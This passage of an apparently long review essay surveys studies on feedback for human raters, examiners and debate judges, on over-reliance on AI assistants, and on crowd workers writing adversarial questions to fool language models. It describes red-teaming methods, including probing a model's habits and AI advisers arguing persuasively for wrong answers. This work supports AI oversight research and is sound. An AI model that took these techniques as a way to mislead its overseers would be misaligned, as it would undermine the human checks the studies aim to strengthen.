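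Rosales Sánchez and colleagues' own results are also more modest than those of the meta-analyses. They trained 85 students and 42 employees to assess an office worker shown in a video. Frame-of-reference training combined with lessons on the dimensions of performance increased participants' knowledge of what they were assessing. But ratings of the worker's tasks came closest to the experts' in the group that received frame-of-reference training together with lessons on observation and common rating errors. Each group of students had fewer than 20 people, so this result needs repeating.

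Rosales Sánchez and colleagues cite evidence that training focused mainly on warning people about rating errors reduces biases like excessive generosity but can also make ratings less accurate. For example, a manager who learns that she is too generous might lower all her scores, including the ones that were right.

### Feedback to examiners on language tests

Language examiners often differ in severity, meaning that some consistently give lower marks than others for the same performance. Individual feedback can show an examiner that she is stricter than her colleagues without anyone having to claim that a particular mark was wrong.

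Huang and Chen (2022), in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, randomly assigned 93 people with no rating experience to get individual feedback once, twice or not at all. Both feedback groups ended up less extreme in their severity or leniency than the control group. Those who got feedback twice also gave less erratic marks (less "misfit") than those who got it once.

Huang and Chen also checked whether the improvements lasted. The group with two rounds of feedback kept its improvement in severity, while the group with one round kept its improvement in misfit. It's not obvious why the groups would differ in this way, so this is weak evidence about how many rounds an organiser should provide.

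Experienced examiners may be harder to change. *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency* (Sundqvist, Sandlund and colleagues, 2020) describes training for eleven Swedish primary school teachers, who had marked the national English test almost five times on average. Each teacher assessed ten speaking performances and then got an email comparing her marks with the group's and with the official benchmarks. At a training day, the teachers discussed whether they were "hawks" (strict), "doves" (lenient) or "blackbirds" (close to the benchmark), then worked in small groups to compare their marks on further recordings.

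When the teachers assessed another set of performances, they ranked pupils more consistently, but their differences in severity had grown. There was no control group, and with eleven people, a few unusual changes could have produced this result. Some teachers may also have overcorrected. The researchers had told them that the group was already close to the benchmarks but slightly strict, and some may have responded to this more than others.

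Sundqvist and colleagues also cite Weigle (1998), who concluded that training is better at making each examiner predictable than at making different examiners give the same marks. *Investigating the effect of classroom-based feedback on speaking assessment* (2022) reports that experienced raters benefited less than inexperienced ones, and that the effects of training might not last.

How much a rater's severity matters in AI oversight depends on the task. If one rater scores two answers 80 and 60 for quality, and a stricter rater scores them 55 and 35, they prefer the same answer. Correcting the stricter rater would gain nothing if the developer only wanted to know which answer was better. It would matter if the developer blocked every answer with a harm score above 50, because whether an answer was blocked would then depend on who rated it.

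### Clearer rules

When raters disagree because the guidelines are vague, the organiser can rewrite the guidelines instead of correcting the raters. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) tested how much difference this makes by randomly assigning 307 people to one of three versions of the instructions for labelling photographs of 100 building entrances as barrier-free or not.

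| Instructions | What they said | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | Wheelchair users must be able to enter without another person's help | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | No steps, though a small doorstep may be acceptable; ramps must be safe and easy to use | 76.8% |
| Clear rules | No steps; a doorstep of up to 2 cm is acceptable; ramps must also have a handrail | 85.6% |

Clear rules cut the error rate from 25.1% to 14.4%. The incomplete rules barely helped, so most of the gain came from the few details they left out.

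The researchers also offered half of the participants a £3 bonus, on top of £4.50 base pay, if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct. Accuracy was 80.1% with the bonus and 78.2% without it. People who could earn the bonus took 27% longer per image, whereas clear rules added only 15% compared with the general standard. These figures exclude the work of writing the rules, which an organiser does only once.

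However, the experiment partly measured whether people knew the researchers' definition. One of the researchers had labelled the photographs using the clear rules, which only one group saw. A participant given the general standard might reasonably think that a wheelchair user could manage a short, gentle ramp without a handrail, and the researchers would mark her wrong. Laux and colleagues acknowledge this objection but reply that people with the rules still made mistakes, that the rules came from German building codes, and that people shouldn't each have their own idea of what counts as accessible.

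Even so, the result is useful to organisers, who often mark raters against a definition they haven't fully explained. Raters would be slow to learn the handrail rule from correctness feedback on individual ramps, and organisers could instead state it in one sentence of the guidelines before anyone starts.

Rules work best when the task is repetitive and the relevant facts are easy to see. A rater can check for a handrail at a glance, but she may need practice to judge whether a source supports a claim. *Teaching raters to see* (Setnik, Park and colleagues, 2026), a paper on assessing health professionals, notes that "a rubric does not do the seeing for you". It recommends that raters practise on simple examples with immediate feedback, then on realistic recordings, and then discuss with experts the cases people still disagree about.

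### Adjusting the scores instead of the raters

An organiser can also leave the raters alone and allow for their habits statistically. Raj's method, PEBS, does this for ratings of AI answers. It starts with the score that a reward model gives an answer and predicts the score that a particular rater would give it:

rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset

Stricter raters have lower offsets, and raters who spread their scores more widely have larger slopes.

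With only a few ratings from someone, both numbers could be far off by chance. PEBS therefore combines each rater's own estimate with the average for all raters. The weight on her own estimate is

τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much raters truly differ from each other and V is the uncertainty in her estimate, both measured as variances. Suppose that a rater's scores seem to be 15 points below average, that τ² is 100, and that single ratings vary around her usual level with a variance of 500. After 5 ratings, V is 500/5 = 100, so the weight is 0.5 and the method treats her as 7.5 points strict. After 45 ratings, V is about 11, the weight is 0.9, and the adjustment grows to 13.5 points.

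Raj tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. For 1,394 raters, the typical prediction error fell from 25.52 points with one formula for everyone to 23.33 points with PEBS, or by 8.58%. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, so most of the benefit came from knowing who was strict and who was lenient. On a dataset of harm ratings, the full method reduced the error by 9.66%.

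That is a modest gain for a method that requires nothing from the raters, and predictions got worse for 28.1% of them. The method needs at least five ratings from a person before it beats the common formula, and it pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average. If members of a minority group each contribute only a few ratings, it will understate how much they differ from everyone else. Raj recommends checking for this when unusual views matter to a decision.

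PEBS also can't correct bad judgement. It predicts the score the rater actually gave, so if she always approves invented citations, even a perfect prediction would reproduce that mistake. Because it only shifts and stretches each person's scale, it doesn't change the prediction of which of two answers she will prefer. Accuracy at predicting those preferences was 68.34% both with and without the adjustment. On a dataset of ordered preferences rather than 0–100 scores, the method reduced error by only 0.47%. Much commercial preference data consists of choices between answers, which leave little for this kind of adjustment to correct.

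### A common standard or preserved disagreement?

People who want raters to share a standard are usually concerned about someone who is harmed when raters differ. Sundqvist and colleagues want grading to be fair to pupils, who could get different grades for the same performance depending on who marks it. Laux and colleagues are concerned about wheelchair users, who need "barrier-free" to mean the same thing at every entrance. Setnik and colleagues want less random variation in high-stakes assessments but accept that meaningful differences between experts may remain.

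The case for preserving disagreement comes mainly from researchers who study opinions and offence. Dsouza and Kovatchev cite Leonardelli and colleagues (2021), who argued that disagreement is inherent in judging offensive language and opposed forcing annotators to harmonise their judgements. They also cite Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), who argued that pooling preferences for RLHF favours majority opinion and ignores minorities. Raj reports that Conitzer and colleagues (2024) treat combining conflicting feedback as a problem of social choice, the study of how groups should turn individual preferences into a collective decision. On that view, a developer who takes the majority's preference has chosen a voting rule and should be able to defend it.

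The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly address different questions. Nobody proposes preserving diverse views on factual questions such as whether a journal article exists. Laux and colleagues, who make the strongest case for rules, accept that rules can do harm where diverse views are valuable.

The harder cases involve both a rule and a personal judgment. A developer may decide that its chatbot should never joke about dementia, and can then fairly correct a rater who overlooks such a joke. But raters' agreement with the rule doesn't show how many people would find the joke offensive. To learn both, the developer could ask two questions: "Does this answer break the rule on jokes about illness?" and "Do you find it offensive?" Raters could get correctness feedback on the first question but not on the second.

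Feedback on the second question could still address carelessness. The organiser might show a rater the same answer twice, a few weeks apart, and tell her if her reactions differed. She could then decide whether she had misread the answer or changed her mind, without learning what anyone else thought. None of these studies tested this on people who rate AI outputs, but the idea fits Weigle's conclusion that examiners learn to be consistent with themselves more easily than with each other.

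## Can feedback teach people how far to trust themselves and an AI assistant?

A rater who reacts differently to the same answer the second time she sees it learns that her judgment was less certain than it felt. Feedback can also show her directly how often she is right when she feels sure. If she works with an AI assistant, she also needs to know when to believe it.

In psychology studies, this kind of feedback usually makes students, forecasters and intelligence analysts less overconfident, often after one or two rounds. The studies of AI debates and AI assistants examine oversight directly, but they mostly compare ways of presenting an AI's advice rather than kinds of feedback.

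### Scoring a rater's confidence

Suppose a rater says she is 90% sure of every rating and is right 70% of the time. The Brier score squares the gap between her stated probability and what happened. When she is right the gap is 0.1, and when she is wrong it is 0.9, so her average score is:

0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

If she said 70% instead, it would be:

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

A lower score is better, so hers improves even though she gets no more ratings right. She would also score 0.25 if she said 50% every time, so by this measure her overconfidence cancels out everything she knows.

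The score rewards honesty. If she thinks she has a probability p of being right but reports q, she should expect a score of:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report affects only the first term, which is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. She therefore can't expect to gain by reporting anything other than what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

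If the organiser averaged the gaps without squaring them, the rater would do best by claiming to be certain. Saying 70% would score 0.42, saying 90% would score 0.34 and saying 100% would score 0.30.

A rater can be perfectly calibrated and still not very useful. If she says 70% about everything and is right 70% of the time, the organiser can't tell which ratings to recheck. Suppose she instead says 90% about half of her ratings and 50% about the other half, and is right at those rates. She is still right 70% of the time, but her Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.17, and the organiser knows which half needs a second reader. Psychologists call this ability to tell more reliable ratings from less reliable ones discrimination, or resolution. The Brier score combines it with calibration, so the organiser can't tell from a better score alone which of the two has improved.

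### Training people to be calibrated

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the most intensive training experiment. People made 2,200 judgements over 11 sessions of 200 each. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) describes the questions as general knowledge with two possible answers. After each session, each person got a graph comparing their stated confidence with how often they had been right, and discussed it with an experimenter for five to ten minutes.

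Participants in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's first experiment became considerably better calibrated, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The researchers found the same pattern in a shorter, three-session version. So 200 judgements and one good explanation may be enough to improve people's calibration.

The sudden improvement suggests that the feedback was responsible, since you'd expect practice to help more gradually. But the feedback included a personal conversation, and a graph sent by a program might not work as well. The two experiments also trained only 24 people, about a third of whom already used probabilities well on some tasks.

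The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A rater who learns to be realistic about how accurate her fact-checking is may therefore still be overconfident when she judges code.

*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared several kinds of feedback. People made 55 forecasts of football results in each of four sessions and got feedback before each of the last three. One group learned only the results. Others also got statistics on their performance, such as how well calibrated they were or how well they told likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

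Only calibration feedback clearly worked. It reduced people's tendency to give probabilities that were too high, and the improvement again came in a single step, this time between the second and third sessions. By then people had made 110 forecasts and received feedback twice. Learning the results had very little effect. Feedback on discrimination helped hardly any more, probably because telling people they are bad at picking winners doesn't teach them anything about football.

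This matters for visible test items, because a message that says only "right" or "wrong" resembles the feedback that failed. A rater would discover from such messages that she was overconfident only if she remembered how sure she had been each time and kept count. A program can easily do this for her and report, for example, "You said 90% on 40 items and were right on 28."

But the program needs enough items per rater. A perfectly calibrated rater who is 90% confident in each of ten ratings will, by chance, get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time, and feedback based on those ratings would make them look seriously overconfident. With 40 ratings, the same rater would almost never get 28 or fewer right.

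Feedback on results alone sometimes works. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, cite several studies in which learning the right answers improved calibration, and others in which people overcorrected and became underconfident. They also mention weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who are all very well calibrated and soon find out whether they were right. However, these groups have made the same kind of judgement many times, and bettors with poor judgement may soon stop betting.

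Forecasting tournaments, in which people predict political events over months or years, are closer to ordinary work. Kelly and Mandel count Mellers and colleagues' 2014 tournament study among those that support feedback. They also report that Moore and colleagues (2017) found that people were better calibrated after training that included feedback, mainly because they were less overconfident. But the tournaments' short tutorials taught several techniques at once, and practice also made forecasters more accurate, so we can't credit the gains to feedback alone.

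### Less confident or better at judging?

Stone and Opel tested whether calibration feedback and teaching improve different things. They showed slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art history and asked for the probability that each artwork came from the later of two periods. After 100 slides, one randomly chosen group got a calibration graph and a few minutes of individual advice. A second group got a 30-minute art history lesson and a short quiz, and a third did an unrelated task. All three groups then judged another 100 slides.

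The table gives the results for the harder half of the slides. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage correct.

| Group | Correct | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 56.2% → 58.3% | 18.8 → 10.6 points | 0.293 → 0.259 |
| Art history lesson | 57.0% → 71.4% | 17.6 → 18.4 points | 0.287 → 0.233 |
| Neither | 58.2% → 60.4% | 18.8 → 16.8 points | 0.286 → 0.273 |

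Calibration feedback made students' confidence more realistic but made them no better at dating art. The lesson made them much better at dating art but left them just as overconfident. Only the lesson improved the Brier score significantly more than doing nothing. Even after calibration feedback, students scored slightly worse on the hard slides than they would have by answering 50% every time.

Results on the easier slides show a risk in each method. The lesson raised students' overconfidence from 4.1 to 11.2 points, so their confidence grew faster than their knowledge. The calibration group went from 4.2 points overconfident to 2.2 points underconfident. Raters who are taught how to trace citations may likewise catch more false ones but become too sure of the rest, so an organiser could follow the lesson with calibration feedback.

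The slight underconfidence could mean that calibration training just teaches people to lower their confidence on every answer, rather than to recognise their own mistakes. Kelly and Mandel found signs of this. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took a commercial online course of three to four hours, which included 200 practice judgements in six tests with feedback. Before and after the course, they answered 20 true-or-false questions about city populations, stating their confidence each time, and gave 20 ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

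Before the course, the analysts were overconfident and gave ranges that were too narrow. Afterwards, their calibration on this task was much better. They were already underconfident on the true-or-false questions, and the course made them more so. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly reduced confidence rather than improving analysts' sense of when they were right.

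The study had no comparison group, and the course spends much more time on overconfidence than on underconfidence. A more balanced course might have done better. The average result is also misleading. Across both tasks, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 21 points to 1, but the analysts were still overconfident on one task and underconfident on the other, and the two errors nearly cancelled out.

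The same could easily happen with raters, because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. If a rater learns from a batch of difficult legal answers that she should be less sure of herself, she may start to doubt simple ratings she nearly always gets right. Separate figures for each type of task would help her avoid this.

Lichtenstein herself came to doubt the value of calibration training. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argue that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". They show that people who learn each outcome before making the next judgement should always expect to be well calibrated, while people without that feedback should expect it only if they see the events as independent.

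A rater might check 50 claims against one reference website that she is 90% sure is reliable. If the site is reliable, she will get nearly all the claims right, and if it isn't, she may get most wrong. Neither result will be close to 90%, although 90% may have been a sensible estimate. Before telling her to be less confident in general, an organiser should check whether her confident mistakes have a single cause. If they do, telling her that the website is unreliable would be more useful.

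### Judges in AI debates

A person judging an AI's arguments has to decide how far to trust a system that may know more than they do. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and point out flaws in each other's arguments, and a person decides which answer is right. Proponents hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, mainly with human debaters who stood in for more capable future AI systems. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Judges saw only the arguments and short quotations from the story. After each round, they stated how likely they thought each answer was and chose whether to continue. In other sessions, called "consultancy", a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the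 time.

The researchers scored judges with this rule:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

A perfect score is 0, and a judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Like the Brier score, this rule is strictly proper, and Michael and colleagues prove that judges who misreport their beliefs score worse on average. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score, which can never be worse than 1. A judge who gives the right answer a 1% chance scores −6.6. A judge who always says 90% and is right 70% of the time averages −1.10 even without the penalty for extra rounds, which is worse than saying 50% every time.

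Judges saw the right answer after every debate and wrote down why they thought they had got it right or wrong. The researchers ranked them on a leaderboard but paid them by the hour regardless of their score. They also held regular meetings to review debates that had gone wrong. Much of the advice from these meetings was practical, such as to ask a lone adviser for evidence against the other answer.

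We don't know how much any of this helped, because all of the judges got feedback and Michael and colleagues report no analysis of whether the judges improved with experience. The feedback was meant to make the judges as good as possible, so that the experiment would be a fair test of debate.

Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. Despite the feedback, they remained overconfident in every format when they were at least 90% sure. In human debates, judgements made with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. The feedback may still have reduced overconfidence, but there was no group without feedback to compare against. The judges were given the right answers and their scores, but an average score doesn't show a judge that she becomes overconfident above 90%. They weren't given the kind of feedback that worked for Benson and Önkal, which compares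 people's confidence with their accuracy.

The scoring rule didn't make judges patient either. In a quarter of the human debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round, and in another 8% they had stopped immediately after changing their minds. Debaters therefore had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. Michael and colleagues had deliberately kept the penalty for another round low, so a judge who was 90% sure should have continued if she expected to become just two percentage points surer. They suggest that the time and effort of another round, which they hadn't allowed for, may have discouraged judges from continuing. They recommend requiring at least one more round in these situations, which would probably be quicker than teaching judges to wait.

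In consultancies, by contrast, judges often continued for too long. Their average score was −1.24 with human advisers and −1.16 with AI advisers, so they would have done better by answering 50% at the start. A score that rewards truthful answers gives people a reason to report their doubts, but they still have to work out whether another round of questions is worthwhile.

### Changing the advice instead of giving feedback

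More recently, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debaters in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims about the disease before and after hearing either two AI debaters or one AI adviser, which was again wrong half the time. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after talking to the adviser.

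The final Brier scores were 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with the single adviser. The confidence ratings people gave after talking to the single adviser were less accurate than if they had reported 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. Some participants may not have treated the 0–100 scale as a probability, which would have made both scores worse.

The single adviser was persuasive whether or not it was right. When someone's first answer was wrong and the adviser correctly argued against it, they ended up with the right answer 75% of the time. When their first answer was right and the adviser argued against it, they kept it only 49% of the time.

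*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer AI systems and unfamiliar scientific topics. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while accuracy among people who talked to a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve.

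These experiments compared formats by changing what people heard before they made a final judgement. They didn't test the effect of telling people afterwards how well they had performed. A judge who does better with two debaters hasn't necessarily learned anything that would help her with one. Each person in Carro and colleagues' experiments judged only one debate, so the experiments couldn't show whether people improved from one debate to the next. The researchers did ask some judges about a different claim on the same topic after the debate. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the rise was not statistically significant.

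### Over-reliance on an AI assistant

Raters who use AI help may simply see an AI's assessment of the answer they are rating, and most won't see a debate. Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of such assessments on their fact-checking task. They concentrated on the 280 sentences where their AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence. It was right on only 60.5% of them.

Some raters saw the AI's verdict along with its evidence and reasoning. They were up to 86% accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than raters with no help when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled out most of the benefit of the AI's help.

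Raters still followed the AI too often when it was wrong, even though the instructions warned them in several places that the information could be misleading. Some versions also displayed the AI's confidence, which was fairly well calibrated and never above 62% on these sentences. Showing the verdict alone did not cause a statistically significant drop, but showing it with a confidence score did.

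The most successful version showed only search results and quotations selected by the AI, without a verdict or any reasoning. This evidence helped when the AI's hidden verdict was right. Raters who saw it were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. The evidence did no detectable harm when the verdict was wrong, as raters who saw it were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those without help, a difference that could be chance.

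When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with raters who had become better at the task, the evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, which showed the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, now made raters less accurate than they were with no help. How far a rater should trust an assistant depends on her own skill, so advice that suits her at first may be wrong once she improves.

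*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on why people accept wrong answers from an AI. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023 that was right on 75% of them. The participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Before the conversation, half of them read the AI's arguments for both possible answers, which was meant to make them less inclined to look only for support for the AI's view.

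This preparation made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not more accurate overall. An overall gain is difficult when the AI is usually right. If it is right three times out of four, a 9-point gain in accuracy on the questions it gets wrong is cancelled by a 3-point loss on the others. The preparation could still be worthwhile where missing an AI's error is much worse than rejecting a correct answer.

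In the second experiment, people read long answers from the same AI and then researched them online. Afterwards they were more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. This seems to conflict with the fact-checking study, where evidence was the safest form of help. Recchia and colleagues' participants knew the AI's answer before they started looking, whereas the fact-checking raters who got only evidence never saw the AI's verdict. People may search more fairly when they don't know what the AI has concluded, but this is only a guess, because the tasks and the AI systems differed too.

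Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with an AI had outperformed both the AI and people working alone. On factual questions, those who talked to the AI for more than one turn were less likely to get the right answer. Much of the original success may have come from a simple strategy of answering when they already knew the answer and otherwise believing the AI. That works well as long as people know things the AI doesn't, which will happen less often as AI systems improve.

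### Noticing whether the AI is improving

People who use an assistant for weeks also form an impression of whether it is getting better. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested how reliable such impressions are. In this study, people gave feedback to the AI rather than the other way around.

In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed three rounds of photographs in which an AI had supposedly marked human faces. Some only said whether each photograph was marked correctly, while others also fixed the boxes around the faces. The researchers told half of the participants that the system was learning from their responses, but the system never changed and was right 80% of the time in every round.

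People nevertheless thought the system was getting worse, and those who fixed the boxes perceived a greater decline than those who only reported errors. Whether they believed the system was learning made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people remember errors better after spending time on them. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups in this experiment.

In the next experiments, people checked whether an AI had correctly sorted textbook passages into history or computer science. Some could also change the list of words that supposedly mattered most to its decision, a more subjective task than locating a face. This time people thought the system was improving, although again it wasn't. Those who had corrected nothing thought so too, so correcting it can't have been the cause.

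The AI's accuracy was constant and equal in both tasks, but people thought it had declined in one and improved in the other. If a developer asks its raters whether a new version of an assistant is better, their answers may depend more on the task than on the assistant. It would be safer to give raters the assistant's measured accuracy on each type of work.

### Giving raters feedback on their reliance

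An ordinary accuracy score is a poor guide to whether someone trusts an AI assistant too much. If an AI labels 100 test items as safe or harmful and gets 80 right, a rater who accepts all of its labels scores 80%. Another rater who accepts 68 of the 80 right labels and overrules 12 of the 20 wrong ones also scores 80%.

Only the second rater catches any of the AI's mistakes. The organiser could show this by reporting two figures to each rater:

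| | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| AI's wrong labels overruled | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| AI's right labels accepted | 80 of 80 | 68 of 80 |

The first rater needs to know that she is missing every error. The second helps but rejects too many correct labels, so she might benefit from seeing what the AI's real mistakes have in common.

The problem gets worse as the assistant improves. If the AI is right on 95 of every 100 test items, a rater who always agrees with it will be told she was right 95 times and wrong five times. She will probably conclude that checking isn't worth the effort, much as people who search for rare targets become reluctant to report one. An organiser could include more items that the AI gets wrong, but should tell raters that errors are less common in the real work, or they may become too suspicious of the assistant.

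The answer key must also be independent of the AI. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, an AI's measured performance rose significantly when the researchers graded it against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. An organiser who used such labels as the key for test items would tell raters they were right when they had copied the AI's mistakes.

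## What feedback helps red-teamers find more failures, and more kinds of them?

Red-teamers can usually see at once whether an attempt has worked, but the system's reply doesn't show whether the failure is new or serious.

A red-teamer who rewords one request for "three peer-reviewed sources" forty times sees each invented citation as another success. If she judges only by the replies, she has good reason to keep rewording the same request.

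In the best experiments on this problem, crowd workers tried to write questions that AI models would get wrong. This is similar to red-teaming, but the failures were mistakes in reading comprehension, not harmful outputs. The models are obsolete, so the results are useful mainly for what they show about the crowd workers. Research on red-teaming itself includes a review, a simulation and a large paid exercise, but none compared different kinds of feedback.

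### Writing questions to fool a model

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned crowd workers to three groups. Everyone wrote five questions about each short Wikipedia passage they saw and highlighted the answers. One group tried to fool a language model called BERT, and another tried to fool one called ELECTRA. Both groups saw their model's answers as they worked. The third group wrote questions without a model.

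Writers earned 75 cents for five questions, plus 15 cents for each one that fooled the model, so fooling it with all five doubled their pay. The experiment therefore tested instant feedback and a bonus together.

Trying to fool BERT made the questions only slightly harder for RoBERTa, a model the writers had never seen. RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer to 28.6% of a random sample of their questions, compared with 32.7% of questions written without a model. The difference is about two standard errors, and it may be exaggerated because the researchers took both samples from passages on which someone had fooled BERT.

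The writers' choice of questions changed more clearly. The table shows how often three opening words appeared in samples of 1,130 questions.

| First word | Written without a model | Written to fool BERT | Succeeded in fooling BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 36.8% | 43.5% | 51.9% |
| Who | 19.5% | 16.1% | 14.1% |
| When | 13.1% | 9.1% | 4.4% |

The last column suggests that BERT was good at questions about people and dates. Writers who could see its answers asked fewer of these, partly shifting towards the kinds that BERT got wrong more often. They also seem to have asked more questions that needed numerical reasoning (18 of 100 sampled questions, against 7 of 100 from writers without a model). Writers facing ELECTRA showed no such increase (9 against 10). So people were probably learning the weaknesses of the particular model they faced, rather than how to write hard questions in general.

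That helps an organiser find where one system is weakest. It is less useful for a broad survey, because a writer who has found something that works can earn more by repeating it than by trying something new. Kaushik and colleagues suspect that their bonus encouraged this repetition.

The researchers also trained new models on the questions. Models trained on a random sample of attempts usually did better on other datasets than models trained only on the successful ones, possibly because the successes covered a narrower range. Some attempts may also have counted as successes only because the writer had highlighted the wrong answer, since other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. Either way, red teams should keep their failed attempts as well as their successes.

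### Learning one model's habits

In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe what it was like to write 100 questions meant to fool a model that never changed. All three had postgraduate training in linguistics and language technology.

When the question writers worked alone, their success rate rose from 0% in the first session to 44%, 50% and 61% in later ones. This looks like learning, although it is based on only 43 questions and the passages varied in difficulty. Part of what they learned was specific to this model. It tended to give short answers, so they wrote questions that needed long ones, which would help them much less against a model without this tendency.

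Working in pairs did not clearly help. Pairs succeeded 57% to 62% of the time and took about as long to find each success as one person did, so each success required nearly twice as much combined working time (46 minutes, compared with 26 for one person). The researchers did find the work less tedious in pairs.

The instant feedback was also sometimes wrong. The website counted the model's answer as correct if it shared enough words with the writer's answer. The writers judged that it missed ten successes and counted two questions as successes because they had selected the wrong answer. A red-teamer who relies on an automatic success signal could likewise abandon a promising idea because the program wrongly scored it as a failure.

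Romero Diaz and colleagues add that many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably unhelpful for real-life uses. They suggest scoring questions for naturalness, but in red-teaming this could discourage the very strange prompts that people who want to misuse a system may write.

### A model that keeps changing

If the model learns from each failure, the same way of fooling it should eventually stop working. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested this over 20 rounds. Crowd workers read a paragraph and wrote statements that either followed from it or did not, and a model predicted which.

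One group wrote without a model, and another faced the same model throughout. A third faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round on all the statements collected so far. Writers in the second and third groups earned a bonus when a statement fooled the model and other workers confirmed the writer's label. Each group wrote 550 statements per round about the same ten paragraphs.

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
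|---|---|---|---|
| Different words used | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of neighbouring words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the most similar other statement | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Share of statements that passed checking | 70% | 65% | 63% |

The group with the updated model wrote the most varied statements, while statements written to fool the fixed model were slightly more alike than those written without any model. This is consistent with people repeating themselves when the model stays fixed and trying new approaches when it changes.

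The differences are small, though. The updated group's statements were about 20% longer than those written without a model, and longer statements contain more word pairs. The similarity scores are better evidence, and they differed by a statistically significant amount between the updated and fixed groups. But differently worded statements can expose the same weakness, so varied wording doesn't prove that writers found more kinds of failure. Wallace and colleagues also don't report assigning people to the groups at random.

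The share of statements that fooled the model stayed roughly constant for the fixed model but fell for the updated one. An organiser looking only at this share would have thought the third group was getting worse, even though its sentences were becoming more complex. The second group's constant share is no evidence that it improved with feedback, but different people may have worked in different rounds, which could hide individual improvement.

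After 20 rounds, a model trained on the third group's statements made 26% fewer errors on a test written by experts than one trained on statements written without a model. This suggests the third group covered more of what the test required. But statements written without a model gave better results for the first four rounds, and the third group's cost about twice as much each. The test also used the same ten paragraphs. On other datasets, models trained on the three groups' statements performed about equally well.

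In this experiment, updating the model worked somewhat like automatically telling red-teamers that a failure was already known. The project was small enough for Wallace and colleagues to collect and check each round of statements in about a day. A developer that can't retrain its system as often might get some of the same benefit by telling red-teamers which failures it already knows about, but this experiment didn't test that.

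### Showing people where to look

A red-teamer who gets instant feedback learns about the attempt she has made, but not what to try next. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) gave writers suggestions from another AI model. They randomly assigned crowd workers to 20 versions of a question-writing task. In some versions, writers could see the target model's answer and earn a bonus for fooling the model. In others, they could ask for suggested questions, which they could use, edit or ignore.

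The table shows six of the versions. The suggestions here were questions that the target model had done badly on. The researchers trained a new model on each set of questions and tested it on a range of other datasets. The last column gives its score out of 100.

| What writers had | Median time per question | Valid questions that fooled the model | Median time per valid success | Score on other datasets |
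|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 57 seconds | 0.63% | 3 hours 12 minutes | 52.0 |
| Model's answers and a bonus | 62 seconds | 1.86% | 1 hour 21 minutes | 58.8 |
| Ordinary suggestions | 56 seconds | 4.02% | 29 minutes | 54.3 |
| Ordinary suggestions, model's answers and a bonus | 63 seconds | 4.66% | 29 minutes | 55.0 |
| Suggestions based on earlier model-fooling questions, model's answers and a bonus | 64 seconds | 6.30% | 21 minutes | 56.7 |
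| The same, plus suggested answers | 44 seconds | 9.46% | 11 minutes | 55.2 |

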